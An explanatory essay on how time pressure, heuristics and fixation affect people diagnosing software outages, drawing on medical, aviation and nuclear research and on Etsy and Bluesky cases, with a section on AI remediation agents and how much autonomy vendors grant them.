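# Time pressure, fatigue and fixation in people and AI agents responding to outages

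## What does an outage demand of the people who respond to it?

An outage, also called an incident, is a disruption of a service serious enough to need an immediate response. Banks, shops, hospitals and messaging apps depend on software that runs day and night across many machines. When part of it fails, engineers must work out what is wrong and restore service while the damage grows, often at night, with customers complaining and executives asking for news. Time pressure, lost sleep, attachment to a first explanation and pressure from other people can each change what they notice and do. Companies now give some of this work to AI agents, and it is not obvious which of these weaknesses the agents share.

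### From the first alert to restored service

Companies that run online services keep some of their engineers on call. For a set period, these engineers must be reachable and respond to alerts within minutes, including at night. The alerts come from monitoring software, which continually measures things like error rates, response times and queue lengths, and pages someone when a measurement crosses a threshold. In many companies, the people on call are site reliability engineers (SREs), who apply software engineering to keeping systems running.

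The STELLA report describes a case that shows the usual stages of an outage response. The report came out of a March 2017 meeting in New York, where SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University, compared failures its members had handled. One member described trouble with an internal service that hundreds of the company's teams used every day to build and test software. The service slowed and stopped responding, and an alert showed that the build machines could not handle their jobs. The engineers found a few dead machines and deleted them, but the slowness continued. They then shut down every running build machine and restarted the service, which looked stable for a while before users reported that builds were not restarting. Another restart seemed to solve that, until a second alert fired for the original fault.

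Only then did the team notice errors in the message server, the component that passes jobs between the other parts. An outside provider hosted the server and had just had a capacity problem in the same data centre. The provider's console showed a healthy server, and its staff told the team that nothing was wrong. The engineers moved to a new message server anyway, worked through the backlog, and the service recovered.

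The team's diagnosis, its current explanation of the cause, changed several times. Each restart was an attempt at mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not anyone has found or removed the underlying cause. The migration was the mitigation that worked. The team normally made such changes through the service that was down, so it used a fallback route it had set up in advance. Many companies prepare for a similar problem with permissions by providing break-glass access, which is emergency permission to act outside the normal safeguards on a production system (the live system that customers use). An engineer with this access might change a setting without the usual review by a second person.

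### Restoring service before explaining the failure

*Dear researchers*, a June 2026 essay by the working reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, argues that incident response has a different goal from debugging, which takes up much of software engineers' ordinary working time. Debugging aims to find the source of a fault and fix it for good, while incident response aims to get the system healthy again as quickly as possible, so responders act on much weaker evidence. If a failure began soon after someone deployed new code, they will undo the deployment (a rollback) simply because the two events coincided. They may also switch off a recent feature, add computing capacity or block a kind of traffic. In April 2026, the social network Bluesky ended an outage with a workaround that its own engineer called "insane", before anyone there had found the root cause.

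This readiness to act has limits. SNAFUcatchers recorded that engineers at the 2017 workshop judged an intervention much riskier when they did not know the cause of the trouble, and looked for ways to test a fix first. Rolling back is less worrying because it returns the system to a state that recently worked, but it may be getting less safe. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, points out that AI coding tools are raising the number of changes that reach production. If dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version may also remove the security patches and bug fixes that arrived in between.

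Four things make the work hard, on Hochstein's account. The plainest is time pressure, since every minute of downtime costs the organisation money. The problem also changes while people work on it. Systems are almost never fully down; they degrade, sometimes quickly, and how bad things are at a given moment determines which interventions responders will consider. Another of the STELLA cases shows what this is like. A faulty upgrade of web-server software was spreading through a fleet of several hundred machines in batches ten minutes apart, and the team had to ask how many machines it could afford to lose while it was still diagnosing. (The site survived on a handful of servers whose automatic updates happened to be broken.)

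Responders also tend to understand only part of the system. Modern services consist of many smaller ones that different teams own, so no engineer has to understand the whole. Outages cross team boundaries, so people from several teams have to piece together an explanation while the failure is in progress.

Responders also work from ambiguous signals. Some errors occur on any normal day, so an error seen during an outage may have nothing to do with it. A service can show every symptom of overload while its processor use looks normal, because the graph averages over many machines and hides the one in trouble. The extent of the damage may also be unclear. Companies often give their own staff new features early, so a fault that employees can reproduce may not affect customers. Engineers sometimes check Downdetector, a public website where users report problems, to find out whether their own service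 is failing. Hochstein writes from experience and gives no measurements, so the essay is good evidence of what practitioners find hard but provides little evidence of how often they fail to overcome each difficulty.

### Displays and mental models

Some of this ambiguity would remain even with perfect monitoring, because nobody can look at running software directly. SNAFUcatchers picture a line with the software and hardware below it and the people above it. Everything that crosses the line passes through some representation, such as a dashboard, a log file or a typed command and its output. Responders infer what happens below the line using a mental model, an internal picture of the system's parts and how they affect one another. These models differ between engineers, and all of them are incomplete and become outdated as colleagues change the software. According to Woods' theorem, a maxim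 that opens the STELLA report, the accuracy of any single agent's model of a system falls rapidly as the system grows more complex.

The third STELLA case shows how badly this can hamper a response. A group of servers was starting up very slowly, and on the main one even the command that lists files took minutes. Engineers found nothing unusual on that server and switched to a backup, which soon slowed as well. The cause was a downstream program that received log messages from the main server. It was accepting them only now and then, so messages piled up. An audit tool also tried to write every command an operator typed to the stalled log, and each command hung until that attempt timed out, so the fault slowed the commands engineers were using to investigate it. They considered a downstream cause only late in the response, and once they stopped the log program, the servers finished starting.

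The consortium's traces of these responses show people forming, testing and dropping several explanations in quick succession. Their skill lay less in knowing the system than in correcting a mistaken understanding of it fast enough. But the members chose their own cases and contained all three outages. The report describes in detail only diagnoses that eventually succeeded, so we cannot learn from it how often engineers stay wrong or what makes that more likely.

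### Borrowing from anaesthesia, aviation and nuclear power

Researchers turn to older fields for those questions. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, procedures and one another, with the aim of designing all of these to suit people. Resilience engineering, a younger branch of safety research, studies how people keep complex systems working through surprises nobody planned for. Hochstein finds the best research on incident response in resilience engineering and the neighbouring field of cognitive systems engineering, and very little of it in software engineering. Much of the tradition goes back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. SNAFUcatchers recount that researchers became intensely interested afterwards in how operators manage a complex system that is behaving abnormally.

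An on-call engineer is in a position much like that of an anaesthetist whose patient's oxygen level is dropping, a pilot with an engine warning, or a reactor operator facing many alarms at once. They all have to diagnose a process while it keeps running, they know it mainly through instruments, and they can do harm by acting too late or by acting wrongly. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power also have research tools that software mostly lacks. Experimenters can put many professionals through the same emergency in a realistic simulator, and official investigators publish detailed accounts of what a crew saw and did, while few companies release anything comparable about their outages.

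If experienced anaesthetists and pilots make the same error under similar demands, it is reasonable to expect software engineers to make it too, since they have no obvious protection against it. Concepts from other fields can also help people recognise a pattern. For example, studies of nuclear control rooms found that, as consequences mount, operators may shift from trying to understand a fault to trying to contain its effects. SNAFUcatchers see a similar shift when engineers decide to move a whole online service to a backup site, a step that may be impossible to reverse.

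The size of an effect measured in a cockpit or an operating theatre does not carry over to outages in the same way. Errors in software may do less harm, because an engineer can often undo an action within minutes, while an anaesthetist cannot take back a drug. But an engineer's mental model probably goes out of date faster than a pilot's, because a large online service may change many times a day, while an aircraft type stays much the same for years. Pilots also rehearse standard emergencies and are awake and on duty when one begins, whereas an on-call engineer may be asleep at home when an outage begins, and then work through a chat channel with people from teams they hardly know. Figures from those other fields are therefore a reason to look for the same mechanism in outages, but a poor estimate of how common it is there. Largely for this reason, Hochstein asks academics for detailed case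 studies of software incidents.

### AI remediation agents

An AI remediation agent is a language model with tools for inspecting a production system and proposing or carrying out repairs. Software around the model runs a query, such as a search of recent error logs, and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on at that step. The model then generates reasoning about the result and selects the next query or a repair. The software executes that choice and adds the output to the context, and the cycle repeats until the service recovers or the agent hands over to a person. Like a human responder, the agent therefore works from representations of the system, such as logs.

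Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's agent, AI Operator. When an alert fires, it runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. It settles on a cause, selects a mitigation and waits for a fixed period. If the alert clears, it stops. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it can't find a cause, or the situation falls outside its permitted limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried. Google has run it on thousands of incidents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that also starts investigating as soon as an alert fires. It reads logs, measurements, code changes and deployment records from the customer's existing tools.

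Google grades such systems by how much they may do alone. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the software investigates and suggests a repair, which a person carries out. At level 2, it can make the change itself once a person has approved it. At level 3, it acts without approval in specific, well-understood situations. At level 4, it would manage whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones, and revise its strategy as it went. AI Operator works at level 3 for minor incidents and level 2 for critical operations. A separate control system can demote a level 3 request to level 2 when conditions in production look risky.

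Other large providers set different limits on what an agent may do without approval. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available in March. By August the agent could also change a customer's systems, but an operator had to approve each operation, according to Classmethod's hands-on account, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which a person approves each infrastructure change, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. The product's documentation, *Run Modes*, recommends Review for production incidents but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, so a customer who keeps the default gets less oversight than Microsoft recommends. When the agent lacks permission for a step, it asks a person for temporary access, according to a companion page, *Run modes*,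 which is similar to break-glass access for a machine.

It is harder to tell how widely companies use these agents. In March 2026 Microsoft counted more than 1,300 of them on its own services, with over 35,000 incidents mitigated and 20,000 engineering hours saved. In another post, Microsoft says 35,000 incidents were "handled autonomously" and 50,000 hours saved, but also describes the agent as "assisting with remediation". These figures show heavy use, but not how many repairs the agent made without a person. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) points out that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already investigate production problems, so a count of specialised products would miss some use. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), many respondents reported widespread use of AI tools in alerting, diagnosis and remediation,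 although the median level of toil, meaning repetitive manual work, rose from 20 to 34 percent in a year. In June, Hochstein thought adoption was still well behind that of AI coding tools and called the agents' diagnoses "hit-and-miss".

In surveys, most organisations keep a person at the approval step. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 90 percent of companies wanted to move toward autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 percent hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Only 19 percent of their IT operations were automated at all, and about half of the companies said they lacked enough oversight of how their agents performed. The survey came from Riverbed, a vendor in this market, so it may overstate enthusiasm for autonomy (The Agile Brand Guide, *New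 Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT*, 2026). A survey of AI agents in general found similar caution, with 13 percent of organisations using fully autonomous agents and people still verifying 69 percent of agents' decisions (APMdigest, *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*). Dynatrace, a monitoring vendor, published the same 69 percent figure and added that 45 percent of organisations had difficulty defining when an agent may act alone.

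Vendors are pushing for more autonomy. In December 2026 the start-up NeuBird launched an agent that acts as incident commander, the person who directs a response, and calls people in when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) bases its account on an interview with NeuBird's president, who added that the agent rolls out security patches under customers' "approvals and gates". The same week AWS previewed a service that uses mathematical proof to keep agents within set rules. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), most of the businesses it is aimed at still have a person review critical decisions and resent the wait. Some specialists in incident response would grant agents much less autonomy. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of the consultancy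 Adaptive Capacity Labs favours read-only access during incidents. She argues that any power to change a system that is great enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

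## What does time pressure do to diagnosis?

Responders who need a diagnosis quickly can save time in three ways. They can stop looking for evidence sooner, pay attention to less of what is in front of them, or apply a simpler rule to the evidence they have. These shortcuts tend to occur together, but they lead to different errors. An engineer who stops early never opens the message server's logs. An engineer whose attention has narrowed has the logs on screen but keeps watching the error graph. An engineer who has switched to a simpler rule may have read everything and still blame the most recent change.

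A deadline does not always have these effects. Psychologists use the term "time pressure" only when a time limit makes people feel they must cope with too little time, so the same deadline can put much more pressure on one engineer than on another.

### Stopping early, seeing less and deciding more simply

In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave 16 clinical questions to 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, with some doctors and nurses. Participants answered first from their own knowledge, then again using a search engine for medical papers that cut them off after three, six or nine minutes. They also rated whether they had had enough time. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36 to 65 percent when participants felt little time pressure, but only from 31 to 41 percent when they felt a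 lot. Under pressure, they also replaced right answers with wrong ones more often and were less confident in their answers.

The gap may overstate the effect of time pressure. The researchers grouped answers by how rushed people felt, and someone who cannot find a useful paper is likely both to feel rushed and to get the question wrong. Other medical studies give mixed results. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment with 42 physicians in which researchers made one group feel that they were falling behind. That group diagnosed written cases faster but less accurately than the control group. Two other studies in the review did not find this. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians under time pressure finished sooner, with no significant change in how often they listed the expected diagnosis.

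Evidence from real cases is thinner. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* covers 55 cases that hospital residents handled. They felt time pressure in only 11 of them, and consulted about eight pieces of information per case whether they felt it or not. Eleven cases are too few to rule out a difference, but residents who feel rushed can often take another minute anyway, which the search engine did not allow. (A limit on an AI agent's running time also cuts its search short, though whether the agent changes its behaviour in anticipation is a separate question.)

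Eye-tracking gives a more direct view of attention. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had students choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with the same average payoff, either within one second or with no time limit. With a stake of 60 yuan, the same sure option might read "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan". Students with one second to choose looked at fewer places and for less time, as expected with so little time. The wording also influenced them more, and they leaned further towards the sure amount when it was described as a gain and towards the gamble when the sure amount was described as a loss.

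The first of the two experiments had only 26 usable participants, and earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure strengthens or weakens this effect. Making a one-second choice about small sums is also very different from responding to an outage. But the result resembles an older finding by Wright, described in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, that people under heavy time pressure considered fewer features of their options and relied more on the negative ones. Responders under similar pressure might give too much weight to an alarming red panel on a dashboard.

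In *Inferences under time pressure* (2008), Rieskamp and Hoffrage studied how people combine evidence. Participants in three experiments looked up information on a computerised board and then made a judgment, and the researchers checked which rule best predicted it. Under low time pressure, a weighted sum of all the available information predicted judgments best. Under high pressure, the best predictor was a lexicographic rule, in which a person decides on the most important clue alone unless it fails to separate the options.

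The two rules can lead to different diagnoses from the same evidence. Suppose an engineer suspects either a faulty release or a network fault. The timing of the failure points to the release, and the engineer gives this clue a weight of 3. The location of the errors and the pattern of delays both point to the network, and each has a weight of 2. The weighted sum favours the network by 4 to 3, but the lexicographic rule picks the release.

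Rieskamp and Hoffrage found the same shift whether they limited the time for each choice or made slow choices costly. The second condition is closer to an outage, which seldom has a fixed deadline but costs money every minute. The shift also seems gradual. In a classification task in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, people relied mainly on one feature when they had to answer fast, and made more use of two less informative features as they got more time.

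### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Psychologists use a simple mathematical model, the drift-diffusion model, to explain why faster decisions contain more errors. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes how a person in this model gathers noisy samples of evidence until the running total reaches a threshold. The total starts midway between two thresholds, one for each possible answer. On average it drifts towards the correct one, but noise sometimes carries it to the wrong one first.

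Call the distance between the boundaries a, the average drift v and the size of the noise s. Then:

Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(va/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Time pressure mainly affects a. People in a hurry settle for less evidence, which in the model means moving the boundaries closer together.

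If va/s² is 3, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(3)), or about 5 percent. Halving a lowers va/s² to 1.5 and raises the error rate to 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18 percent, which is almost four times as high. It also halves a/2v in the formula for time and lowers the tanh term from 0.905 to 0.635, so the person's average decision takes about 35 percent as long as before.

Poor evidence, unlike haste, slows decisions. If v halves instead of a, perhaps because the monitoring is less informative, errors again rise to 18 percent, but the average decision takes 40 percent longer. Extra caution also slows decisions. Doubling a from its original value cuts errors from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent, but more than doubles the time.

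An outage differs from this model in several ways. Responders usually have to think of possible answers themselves rather than choose between two known ones, and they may not think of the right one. They also choose where to look, so evidence does not arrive at a steady rate, and some of it may consistently point the wrong way. In that case v is negative, and more evidence makes an error more likely. The fault can also change while they investigate. Decisions need not be final, because the team can learn from a failed repair and try again. The formulas show the general form of the trade-off, but they can't predict the error rate of a real on-call team.

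### Recognition-primed decisions

Experienced people may not weigh up alternatives at all. The psychologist Gary Klein and his team interviewed fire commanders about recent emergencies, and the commanders denied that they had been choosing between options. They recognised the kind of situation they were in and usually knew at once what to do. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision and set out his explanation in *Decision Making in Action* (1993), a collection he co-edited.

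In Klein's account, recognising a situation gives a person achievable goals, cues to watch, expectations about what should happen next, and a typical action. In the simplest case, they just carry out that action. If there is time, they first imagine how it would play out in this setting. If they foresee a problem, they modify the action or consider the next most typical one. They therefore examine options one at a time and take the first that seems good enough. Events that violate their expectations suggest that they have misread the situation.

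One commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke at the front, and found a fire in a basement laundry chute. He thought it was a new fire climbing a vertical shaft, so he sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. The crews reported that the fire had already climbed past them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the roof, realised that the fire had spread through the building, and switched to search and rescue. He did not list alternatives before either decision.

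Klein's team counted how often people decided by recognition. Urban fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience used it at 80 percent of 156 decision points, some of them trivial. In a second study limited to harder command decisions, the rate was 58 percent for experts and 46 percent for novices. The rate was 42 percent for tank platoon leaders in their first days of training and 60 percent for design engineers who were under no time pressure. Recognition therefore seems to depend on experience at least as much as on time pressure.

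These figures show how people said they decided, mostly in interviews afterwards, not how often they were right. They may also apply less well to software, because Klein found that people tend to compare options more analytically when their data are abstract and alphanumeric, when groups disagree, and when they must justify the decision. All three conditions are common in an outage, where an on-call engineer mostly sees graphs and log lines instead of direct signs such as the smoke a commander can see.

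### Rules of thumb in the Etsy outage of 2014

The best-known source of evidence from software is a master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015). It examines how five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers at the online marketplace Etsy responded to an outage on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season. Allspaw was a senior technology executive at the company.

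Allspaw used process tracing, a method for reconstructing what people noticed, believed and did as events unfolded. The evidence included chat transcripts, records of the dashboards the engineers had opened, the times of code changes, and alert logs. Allspaw also interviewed the engineers, using these records to prompt their memories. Allspaw then classified their activity as diagnosis, coordination or attempts to contain the damage.

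The timeline in *Trade-offs under pressure* begins at 1:06 pm, when people noticed that Etsy's homepage was showing generic trending items instead of a personalised feed. At 1:18, the team saw that a request for the page's sidebar content had become very slow. They discussed switching the sidebar off, and suspected a module that featured a shop. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to one shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they found that the request came from a different module, which displayed posts from Etsy's blog, and that one post linked to the closed shop. Etsy's software normally stored such data for reuse, but it did not store the error produced by the closed shop, so every visit to the homepage triggered a full new request. The team had the post taken down, and between 2:00 and 2:15 they restored the sidebar without the blog module.

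The engineers discussed five hypotheses and, after each, looked for evidence for or against it. Most of their other work went into limiting the damage. Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in their diagnosis. They first looked for a recent software change that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could imagine contributing. Among the possibilities, they pursued the one that came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled either a recent event or an older one that had been hard to diagnose.

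A fourth heuristic was to rely on colleagues to review a repair more than on automated tests. Engineers twice pushed changes out without waiting for the tests to finish, so time pressure can alter the safeguards around a repair as well as the diagnosis. A colleague can read a small change in a minute and knows what the team is trying to do, but may share the team's mistaken idea of the cause. An automated test isn't affected by that mistake, but it checks only what someone thought to test for.

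Matching symptoms to past events closely resembles Klein's recognition, but Klein's commanders could rarely name a particular earlier fire they had relied on. Long experience had merged their cases into a general sense of what was typical. Engineers who see fewer serious outages, in systems that keep changing, may have to rely on individual memories. A single vivid outage would then influence them more than it should, although Allspaw's study did not test this.

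One case cannot show how common these heuristics are, or how often they mislead people. The response went well, took place in the early afternoon and lasted about an hour. Allspaw did not compare it with the same engineers diagnosing a fault at leisure, so they might have used the same rules without any time pressure. His position gave him unusually good access, but also made the study an insider's account. The study does show in detail that a team can use shortcuts and still keep testing its ideas.

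### Bluesky's workaround

*April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) is an engineer's account of a longer and messier outage at Bluesky. Calabro received an alert on Saturday 4 April and first suspected a problem with Bluesky's connections to the outside world, but the network monitoring looked normal. He did notice a burst of errors showing that one of Bluesky's programs was running out of ports, the numbered slots that an operating system assigns to network connections.

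The error message was "address already in use". In *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up*, Hochstein says he would have taken this to mean that two programs were trying to listen on the same port. Calabro saw at once that the program had used up the ports it needed for outgoing connections. Hochstein calls this expertise, and it is a good example of diagnosis by recognition.

Calabro knew that the ports had run out but not why, and he spent most of the weekend looking for the cause while the service ran poorly. On Monday the problem became much worse, and for about eight hours Bluesky went down intermittently for roughly half its users. Each failed connection produced a log entry, and the program was soon trying to write millions of entries a second. This used up memory until the operating system killed the program. When the program restarted, its old ports were still unavailable,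 because the system keeps a port out of use for about a minute after its connection closes. The program again could not connect properly, and the cycle repeated.

The team broke the cycle without knowing what had started it. Their program was making all these connections from a single internal address, and each address has a limited number of ports. They changed the code to pick a random internal address for every connection, which gave it far more ports. That stabilised the service on Monday. They found and fixed the cause on Wednesday, then removed the workaround.

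The cause was an internal service that Bluesky had launched the week before. It looked harmless because it sent fewer than three requests a second, but some of them asked for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once, while a typical request asked for 1 to 50. The code that handled these requests was also the only part of the program that didn't limit how many lookups it could run at the same time. Looking for recent changes, as the Etsy engineers did, would have been the right approach, but the change was several days old and the monitoring did not separate traffic by client.

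During the outage, Bluesky's public status page blamed an outside provider, a mistake Calabro later apologised for. He had been looking at network traces that showed substantial data loss between a cloud provider and Bluesky's data centre. The loss was real but had not caused the outage. Calabro does not say how much the pressure to post an update mattered, so we can't confidently blame the mistake on haste. The incident does show how evidence can support the wrong explanation for a while, which the drift-diffusion model would treat as negative drift.

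The workaround depended on a correct partial diagnosis. The team knew which resource had run out and could supply more of it without knowing what was consuming it. They had known about the ports since Saturday. An earlier workaround might have prevented Monday's failure, although Calabro could not have known on Saturday that the problem would get so much worse.

### Putting numbers on pressure with SPAR-H

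Models of nuclear accident risk include operators as well as pumps and valves, so safety analysts have to estimate how often people under pressure will fail. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts with a basic error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis or 1 in 1,000 for an action, and multiplies it by a number for each of eight conditions, such as stress or the quality of procedures.

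Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced where the numbers came from. Many go back to THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates. These are the ones most relevant to a rushed diagnosis:

| Condition | Multiplier | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time | 10 | THERP's error rate for a diagnosis within 20 minutes, compared with 30 |
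| High stress | 2 | THERP's figure for skilled staff under a heavy task load |
| Extreme stress | 5 | THERP's figure for skilled staff under threat |
| Degraded fitness for duty | 5 | Set slightly above the figure in another method, HEART |

Consider an engineer who is unwell or exhausted, under high stress, and has barely enough time. The multipliers come to 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and 100 times the basic rate of 0.01 is 1, or certain failure. With extreme stress the result would be 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. The SPAR-H manual therefore prescribes a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable. With N for the basic rate and M for the combined multiplier:

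Error probability = NM / (N(M − 1) + 1)

The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. The odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, so the engineer has about a 50 percent chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. Extreme stress would raise that chance to about 72 percent. With scarce time alone, it would be 10 percent.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. Time and stress, for example, overlap because people are often stressed by being short of time. The 1995 version of the method treated time, stress and complexity as a single factor, and later versions split them, so an analyst may now count the same pressure twice. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP itself gives an error rate of 25 percent, while SPAR-H gives 5 percent. Data on extreme stress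 are scarce because putting people under it for an experiment is difficult and ethically doubtful.

The multiplier for fitness for duty has an even weaker basis. In 1995 the developers found little evidence for distinct levels of impairment and chose a multiplier of 25 as a precaution. They introduced the present figure of 5 in 1999. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) reviews research on human error as the foundation for a new method that would address limitations of the existing ones.

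The figures are even weaker for software outages. The basic diagnosis error rate of 1 in 100 is an estimate for trained control-room staff who have 30 minutes, and I know of no reason to start from the same rate for a team facing an unfamiliar fault in a changing system. A single error probability also fits poorly with a response like Etsy's, in which engineers went through five hypotheses in an hour. SPAR-H is a useful record of which conditions safety analysts worry about and how they expect those conditions to combine, but its percentages are not a sound basis for predicting how a company's engineers will perform.

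### Are fast heuristics errors or skill?

One view of these shortcuts is that they lead to errors, because people who consult less evidence and rely on a single clue will miss things that a fuller analysis would catch. The experiment on medical searches supports this view, as does Gong and colleagues' finding that hurried people are more easily swayed by wording. Klein also accepts that recognition can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception, for example when officers try to anticipate the worst thing an enemy might do.

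On the other view, shortcuts are a skilled response when full analysis is too slow or impossible. Rieskamp and Hoffrage concluded that people choose their strategies adaptively. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* cites research in which hurried decisions were less accurate but still earned rewards at an efficient rate. According to *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, a rule that relies on one good reason can even be more accurate than a complex one under high uncertainty, partly because a more complex model may be wrong about the world. Allspaw noted that researchers describe much the same shortcuts as "heuristics" or as "skilled intuition", and thought the label mattered little (*Trade-offs under pressure*).

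Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. An experimenter who counts correct answers will see haste as a loss, but for responders, time spent thinking also prolongs the outage. In the drift-diffusion example, if a careful diagnosis takes 40 minutes on average, a hasty one takes 14, which saves 26 minutes of downtime but adds 13.5 percentage points to the error rate. Since 26 divided by 0.135 is about 190, haste is better if a wrong diagnosis does less harm than about 190 minutes of downtime, and caution is better if it does more.

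Undoing a recent release often falls well below that line. If it fails, the team has usually lost a few minutes and learned something, and acting early can protect against some diagnostic failures. Deleting data or moving the whole service to a backup site may fall far above it. So the same shortcut can be sensible for one repair and reckless for another, even when the engineer is equally likely to be wrong.

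I find the skilled-adaptation view more convincing for experienced engineers making reversible repairs, but the evidence for it is limited. Klein's percentages do not measure accuracy, and Allspaw and Calabro describe teams that eventually succeeded. Experience also helps only if the present problem resembles past ones. An engineer who has seen a dozen overloaded databases may recognise the next one in seconds, but may also mistake a different fault with similar symptoms for an overloaded database.

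## Why do responders hold on to a wrong diagnosis?

A wrong first diagnosis does little harm if responders drop it once the evidence contradicts it, as the Etsy engineers did. In other emergencies, people keep treating the wrong fault while signs of the real one are plainly visible, which researchers call fixation.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines fixation as keeping a wrong assessment of the situation, or a wrong course of action, despite having opportunities to revise it. The book builds on a 1990 chapter by De Keyser and Woods, which described fixation in people who control risky, changing systems. The first assessment is usually reasonable, because it fits the little that people know at that point. The problem is that they don't revise it when new evidence arrives.

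Under this definition, a wrong diagnosis counts as fixation only if responders persist with it when cues that could have prompted a rethink are available. The way the incident unfolded must also have steered them towards some ideas and away from others. An engineer who has never learned to read a memory graph is not fixated when she overlooks a memory leak, and neither is a team whose monitoring gives no sign of the fault.

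### Three forms of fixation

De Keyser and Woods distinguished three patterns, which now have slightly different names. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019), a short article for anaesthetists, calls them "this and only this", "everything but this" and "everything is okay".

In the form of fixation called "this and only this", people consider only one diagnosis or solution. Ortega and Nasrullah describe a healthy middle-aged man who came in for oral surgery. The team passed a breathing tube through his nose into his windpipe and found it hard to get air into his lungs. They attributed this to bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and did not consider that the tube might have kinked. The man died from lack of oxygen.

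For example, a team might blame a slow website on an overloaded database. They restart the database, add capacity and restart it again. The site stays slow and the database's measurements look normal, but nobody checks the network. Repetition without results is the typical sign of this form of fixation. Woods and colleagues note that people often see that their action isn't working and still don't change strategy.

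In "everything but this", people consider many explanations but never the right one. They may jump from one action to another, so their behaviour can look incoherent. Suppose a security certificate, which programs use to verify one another's identity, has expired. The team suspects the latest release, then the database, then the cloud provider. The logs contain certificate errors throughout, but everyone assumes the errors are a side effect of something else.

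A medical case in *Behind Human Error* comes close to this form. During heart surgery, a patient's blood pressure fell because a drug that lowers it was flowing freely from an infusion device. As soon as the pressure dropped and the device sounded a second alarm, the doctors switched it off, so they ruled it out as the source. But switching it off did not close the path for the fluid. The device's messages indicated that it was delivering nothing, and an aluminium shield hid the emptying bag. The doctors discovered the problem only when they went to hang a bag of another drug on the same stand, by which time the first bag was nearly empty.

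They had already begun treating the low blood pressure with well-chosen drugs, and the patient came to no harm. In outage terms, their mitigation worked without a diagnosis. An engineer could easily make a similar mistake with a feature that a control panel lists as disabled.

In "everything is okay" fixation, people do not accept that there is a problem, and they explain away signs of one. For example, an on-call engineer might silence an alert about failed payments because the same alert was false twice that week. The average error rate could still look normal because payments are a small part of all traffic. Complaints might be building up in the customer support queue, but she would have no reason to open it if she believed the alert was wrong.

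### Why the first explanation sticks

Fixation is likely in what psychologists call garden-path problems, where early cues point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer and the later cues that point to the right one are usually weaker. Woods and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to people applying a usually reliable method to a problem it does not suit. Blaming the latest release is one such method. If a harmless release goes out two minutes before an unrelated disk fills up, the timing will point to the release much more strongly than a line in a disk report points to the disk.

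Responders are also often right to discount contrary evidence. False alarms are frequent in many complex systems, and an engineer who changed her mind at every odd reading would never finish testing an idea. Woods and colleagues describe a conflict between revising an assessment and keeping it coherent. People can't build a complete picture if their attention keeps shifting, but if it never shifts, they miss the cues that should change that picture. In 1994, they thought researchers had done little work on how practitioners manage this conflict.

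Probability theory can help distinguish reasonable persistence from fixation. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure of a diagnosis, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. She then sees a reading that would be three times as likely if the diagnosis were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 3 to 1, which leaves her 75 percent sure, so she is right to continue. A second independent reading of the same strength makes the odds even, and a third makes them 3 to 1 against, so she would be wrong to still be 90 percent sure.

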